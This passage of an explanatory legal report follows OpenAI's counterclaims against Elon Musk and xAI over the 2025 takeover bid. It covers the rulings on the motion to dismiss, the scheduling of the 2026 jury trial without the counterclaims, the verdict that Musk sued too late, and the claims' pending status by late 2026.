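The motion also attacked the fraud theory as "circular" and inadequately pleaded, according to Mealey's *Musk* (2025). The theory is open to the charge of circularity because OpenAI based it on Musk and xAI concealing that the bid was a sham, and whether it was a sham is in dispute. Federal rules require a party to plead the circumstances of a fraud in detail, but allow it to allege the other side's intentions in general terms. OpenAI had given the offer's date, price and senders, and left only the senders' intentions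 to inference.

### OpenAI's response

In its opposition of 28 May, OpenAI said the bid was "no 'petitioning' of any government body or court", as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI says Musk can't avoid counterclaims in US suit over for-profit status* (2025). It called the bid "rank manipulation" intended to distort the market. OpenAI had a strong answer on petitioning immunity, because the directors who received the letter were not public officials. Its answer to the litigation privilege was less complete, because a lawyer's letter to a private opponent can be privileged.

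OpenAI also accused Musk's lawyers of misdescribing its case by focusing on the letters to regulators. Reuters' *OpenAI argues to keep countersuit against Musk in trial over for-profit shift* (2025) quoted OpenAI as saying that the motion had "no grounding in facts". OpenAI was right that both claims alleged the bid was the wrongful act. But it had also described the letters as part of Musk's conduct and incorporated those allegations into the claims, so his lawyers had some reason to object to them. The two protections mainly limit what a person can be liable for, so a judge may still be able to consider protected statements as evidence of the person's intent in doing something else.

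Musk's side again urged the judge to throw out the counterclaims in June, according to The American Bazaar.

### The order of 12 August 2025

Gonzalez Rogers denied the motion on 12 August 2025. The Hill's *Judge rejects Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI harassment claims* reported that she found the counterclaims "sufficient" to proceed. Swift (2025) noted in *Musk suffers setback in US suit against OpenAI, Microsoft over for-profit transition* that both survived. OpenAI had based the interference claim on the UCL violation, so neither claim could proceed unless she found that it had adequately alleged that violation.

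According to Mealey's, she rejected the litigation privilege because promoting the bid in the media was too far removed from arguing a case in court. In *Rothman v. Jackson* (1996), Michael Jackson's lawyers had publicly accused another lawyer of extortion, and a California appeals court similarly held that the privilege did not cover what they told the press. If it did, anyone with a pending lawsuit could say almost anything to reporters about an opponent without risking liability.

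The emphasis on publicity could make it harder for OpenAI to prove its losses. The board would have had to evaluate the offer even if Toberoff had sent the letter privately. If Musk is liable only for the publicity, OpenAI may have to show what additional harm the publicity caused. Uncertainty among investors and employees would be more relevant than the cost of studying the letter, but OpenAI described the uncertainty much more vaguely.

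Some news reports made the ruling sound broader than it was. The Star's *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court* (2025) said Musk had to face claims about his press statements, social media posts and legal claims as well as his bid for OpenAI. OpenAI had alleged all of those but had not brought a separate claim over each. Swift described the counterclaims more precisely as claims about Musk publicly sharing the letter of intent.

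In the same order, the judge dismissed three of Musk's own claims for good, two of them for civil racketeering, according to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025). Musk had rewritten his complaint after she rejected earlier versions of the racketeering claims, which required him to show that the defendants had run an enterprise through a pattern of crimes such as fraud. MLex's *Microsoft, OpenAI win dismissal of claims in Musk's US case* (2025) quoted her conclusion that communications with Musk in 2015 and 2017 did not show that OpenAI operated as a fraudulent enterprise, and that his newer allegations lacked the necessary detail. She dismissed the third claim, for breach of the implied covenant of good faith (a promise that courts read into contracts), because it duplicated his contract claim. His claims for fraud and breach of charitable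 trust were not among the three.

Gonzalez Rogers ruled only on whether OpenAI had alleged enough to support its counterclaims. She did not decide whether the buyers lacked the money, whether they had deceived anyone or whether OpenAI had lost business.

A year later, in August 2026, Musk answered all 127 paragraphs of the counterclaims, denying among other things that he had been "incensed" in the dispute over control of OpenAI, according to MLex's *Musk replies to Altman's US counterclaims about OpenAI breakup, other disputes* (2026). He also raised the defence of unclean hands, the principle that a party who has behaved wrongly in a matter should not win relief over it. In California, this defence can defeat a claim for damages as well as a request for an injunction. Under the UCL, however, judges can use it to limit the remedy but not to reject the claim.

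## When the counterclaims were to be tried and what became of them

The jury that heard Musk's case in spring 2026 did not try OpenAI's counterclaims. They were still pending that August, when Musk answered them. The delay began with a scheduling decision Gonzalez Rogers made a month before OpenAI filed the counterclaims.

### The early trial on Musk's core claims

A federal judge can try the claims in a lawsuit, including counterclaims, in phases. Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California proposed this in March 2025, in the order that denied Musk's request for an injunction. She thought the full case was unlikely to be ready for trial until 2027 or 2028, but saw a public interest in finding out quickly whether the restructuring was lawful. She offered a trial in autumn 2025 on the charitable-trust claim, possibly with the related contract claims.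 In return, she would require "all ancillary claims to be stayed", meaning put on hold.

Toberoff immediately said that Musk would accept the judge's offer, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. OpenAI agreed to a fast-track trial later that month. On 4 April the judge set a jury trial for spring 2026, about half a year later than she had first offered, according to Reuters' *Musk and OpenAI jury trial to begin in spring next year* (2025).

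OpenAI filed the counterclaims five days after that, so they did not exist when the two sides agreed to an early trial. The judge wanted to expedite the issues that were urgent for the public. By that reasoning, the counterclaims look ancillary, because OpenAI's wish to recover the cost of dealing with a takeover offer is mostly a private matter. However, in May she let Musk take his fraud claims to the early trial along with the charitable-trust claim, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Judge’s ruling gives Musk green light to press forward*. OpenAI could reasonably ask why there was room for those and not for its own claims.

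### Whether to add the counterclaims

Musk's lawyers wanted the counterclaims postponed if the judge did not dismiss them, while OpenAI asked her to keep them in the expedited trial.

OpenAI had several reasons to want a single early trial. In a trial of only his own claims, Musk could present himself as a donor whose charity had betrayed him. If the jury also decided the counterclaims, he would have to explain why he had tried to buy that charity's assets for a group that included his own AI company, and the jurors' view of the bid could affect how they saw the rest of his case. OpenAI also wanted an injunction against further interference, which would be most useful while it was still restructuring and raising money. A trial in 2027 or 2028 would come too late. Separate trials would also require many of the same people to testify about the restructuring twice.

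Musk stood to gain from keeping the jury's attention on OpenAI's conduct. Postponement would also delay close examination of who had agreed to pay for the bid, and the risk of having to pay damages. His lawyers also had a practical reason to want it, because Toberoff had sent the letter of intent and spoken publicly for the buyers, so a trial about the bid might have made him a witness. Professional rules restrict lawyers from being both advocate and witness in the same trial, although California allows it if the client consents in writing.

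There was also a reasonable, non-tactical case for postponing the counterclaims. Musk's claims depended mainly on what the founders had promised one another between 2015 and 2018, while the counterclaims depended mainly on what a group of investors intended in February 2025. Trying both together would have required the lawyers to question the investors and collect their records, which could easily have delayed a trial the judge was trying to bring forward.

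### The July 2025 order on OpenAI's defences

While that request was pending, the two sides also disputed OpenAI's answer to Musk's latest complaint. The answer contained 55 affirmative defences, which are reasons a defendant should win even if the plaintiff's allegations are true. Musk's side asked the judge to strike all 55, or at least sixteen that it considered plainly insufficient. OpenAI replied that it needed so many because Musk had brought so many claims. It called the request to strike them "nothing more than a tactical maneuver to continue to frustrate discovery", according to Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit*.

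On 29 July 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers struck sixteen of OpenAI's defences without holding a hearing or discussing them one by one (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part Motion to Strike*, 2025). She wrote that the parties had "repeatedly over-litigated this case" and that OpenAI's long list of defences was typical of this. She also criticised Musk's side, which had "failed to take the high ground" and had overreached by attacking every defence. She refused to waste the court's time on "the parties' gamesmanship".

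The order concerned OpenAI's defences to Musk's claims, so it did not directly affect the counterclaims. Counting the defences OpenAI lost overstates the damage, because it kept its defence that Musk had sued too late, which later won the trial. But the order shows that the judge was losing patience with both sides' efforts to enlarge the case, which made it a bad time for OpenAI to ask for two more claims in the early trial.

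### How the 2026 trial took shape without them

Two weeks later, on 12 August, the judge let the counterclaims proceed. A claim that survives a motion to dismiss may still have to wait for a later phase, but some news outlets took the ruling to mean that the 2026 jury would hear the counterclaims. PYMNTS's *Judge Lets OpenAI’s Harassment Claims Against Musk Proceed* gave a trial date of 16 March 2026, "with both Musk's claims and OpenAI's countersuit moving forward".

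Later that month, the magistrate judge put off further discovery on the bid, which strongly suggested that the counterclaims would not be tried in March. If the court had expected to try them then, it would have had good reason to let OpenAI start questioning the bidders immediately.

By a hearing on 7 January 2026, the trial date had moved to 30 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won’t Shake Musk’s Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026). Later in January, the judge refused to end Musk's main claims without a trial and sent them to a jury trial in late April. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit was part of Musk's "ongoing pattern of harassment" and that it looked forward to "demonstrating this at trial", Bloomberg Government reported. OpenAI could argue this without the counterclaims, because a defendant can question a plaintiff's motives as part of its defence.

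On 16 March, Gonzalez Rogers signed the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026), which confirmed 27 April as the date for jury selection. She gave Musk and the OpenAI defendants 24 hours each to present their cases on liability, and Microsoft eight hours. The jury would also decide whether Musk had brought each of his claims in time. The order did not mention the counterclaims or allow separate time for them.

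The judge's instructions about punitive damages also suggest that the counterclaims were not part of this trial. She thought the jury was unlikely to consider punitive damages, but she told the defendants to have their financial records ready in a sealed envelope in case it did. She gave Musk no such instruction. If the jury had been trying the counterclaims, it would also have needed information about Musk's and xAI's finances, because OpenAI was seeking punitive damages from both.

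In the same order, the judge declined to split the trial in two, or bifurcate it, but she later changed her mind. By 16 April the parties had accepted her proposal to deal with liability first and remedies second, according to MLex's *Musk, OpenAI, Microsoft agree to bifurcate looming US trial on for-profit conversion* (2026). The jury's role would be advisory, and the second phase would take place only if necessary, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*. This split differed from the one she had proposed in March 2025. It applied only to the claims she had already chosen for the early trial, and the remedies phase would decide what should follow if Musk won. Neither phase included OpenAI's claims against him.

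Musk narrowed the trial further on 24 April, when the judge let him drop his fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). That left his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and a claim that Microsoft had aided the alleged breach.

No known order explicitly assigns the counterclaims to a phase. But the decision to delay discovery and the trial arrangements indicate that the judge had left the counterclaims for later, along with Musk's antitrust claims.

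### OpenAI's letter to the attorneys general

In April 2026, while the counterclaims were on hold, OpenAI wrote to two attorneys general and asked them to investigate Musk's conduct. An attorney general does not have to wait for a private lawsuit to reach trial. California's attorney general, unlike OpenAI, can also enforce the state's Unfair Competition Law without showing a loss of money or property.

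OpenAI's letter seems inconsistent with its counterclaims, which had listed Musk's own letters to attorneys general as part of his campaign of harassment. Both sides were asking public officials to act against a competitor, and petitioning immunity would probably protect all of these letters for the same reason. OpenAI's letter was only a request and did not change the status of the counterclaims.

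### The verdict and Musk's planned appeal

On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had brought his claims too late. Gonzalez Rogers accepted their advisory verdict the same day and dismissed those claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The dismissal left no reason to continue the remedies phase, which had already begun.

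The verdict does not help either side prove its case about the bid. The jurors did not have to decide whether the bid was genuine or had harmed OpenAI. They also did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so Musk can still argue that he made the bid to protect the charity. Musk's claims failed because he filed them too late, but OpenAI filed its counterclaims 58 days after the bid, within California's limits of two years for an interference claim and four for a claim under the Unfair Competition Law.

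The clearest evidence that the counterclaims were outside the trial is a remark that Steven Molo, Musk's lead trial lawyer, made afterwards. He said the appeal should be able to go ahead without waiting for the claims and counterclaims that the judge had not expedited. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* reported his remark and added that the trial had covered only three of Musk's claims. Toberoff, another of Musk's lawyers, told reporters only "appeal", according to The Ringer (2026).

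Molo had to raise this because a party in federal court can normally appeal only after the judge has decided every claim in the case, including counterclaims. The postponement of the counterclaims, which Musk had wanted, could therefore delay his appeal. The judge can make an exception by entering final judgment on some of the claims if she finds no just reason for delay, and Molo said he expected to ask for her approval.

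The two sides also began preparing for a possible second trial phase on Musk's antitrust claims. Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, thought the trial had made those claims harder to prove, and quoted Gonzalez Rogers's remark that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry". Her remark could also weaken OpenAI's case, because its "unfair" theory requires it to show a threat to competition. That is harder to show in a market with many strong competitors, especially when the board rejected the bid within four days.

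### Mediation and the latest known status

By 1 July, Gonzalez Rogers had appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge in Alabama, to mediate. MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the appointment covered Musk's antitrust claims, any other claims or "counterclaims", and "all claims that have not reached Final Judgment". This wording is broad and looks standard, so it would not by itself prove that OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending.

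Musk's answer to the counterclaims in August 2026 is better evidence, because he would have had no reason to respond if OpenAI had withdrawn them or the judge had dismissed them. Under the federal rules, a party has 14 days to answer after a judge denies its motion to dismiss, unless the court sets a different deadline. Musk answered about a year after the ruling, which makes sense if the counterclaims had been on hold while the court dealt with the early trial.

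The counterclaims were therefore untried and pending in August 2026. They were probably subject to the stay that the judge had proposed for ancillary claims in March 2025, but no known order stays them by name. As of early December 2026, no settlement, judgment or trial date for them is known. It is also unclear what came of the mediation and whether Musk got permission for an early appeal.

Even if the parties do not settle, a federal court may not decide the counterclaims, because they are in federal court only through their connection to Musk's lawsuit. If his remaining federal claims end first, Gonzalez Rogers could keep the counterclaims or dismiss them without deciding whether the bid was a sham. If she dismissed them, OpenAI could sue again in state court.
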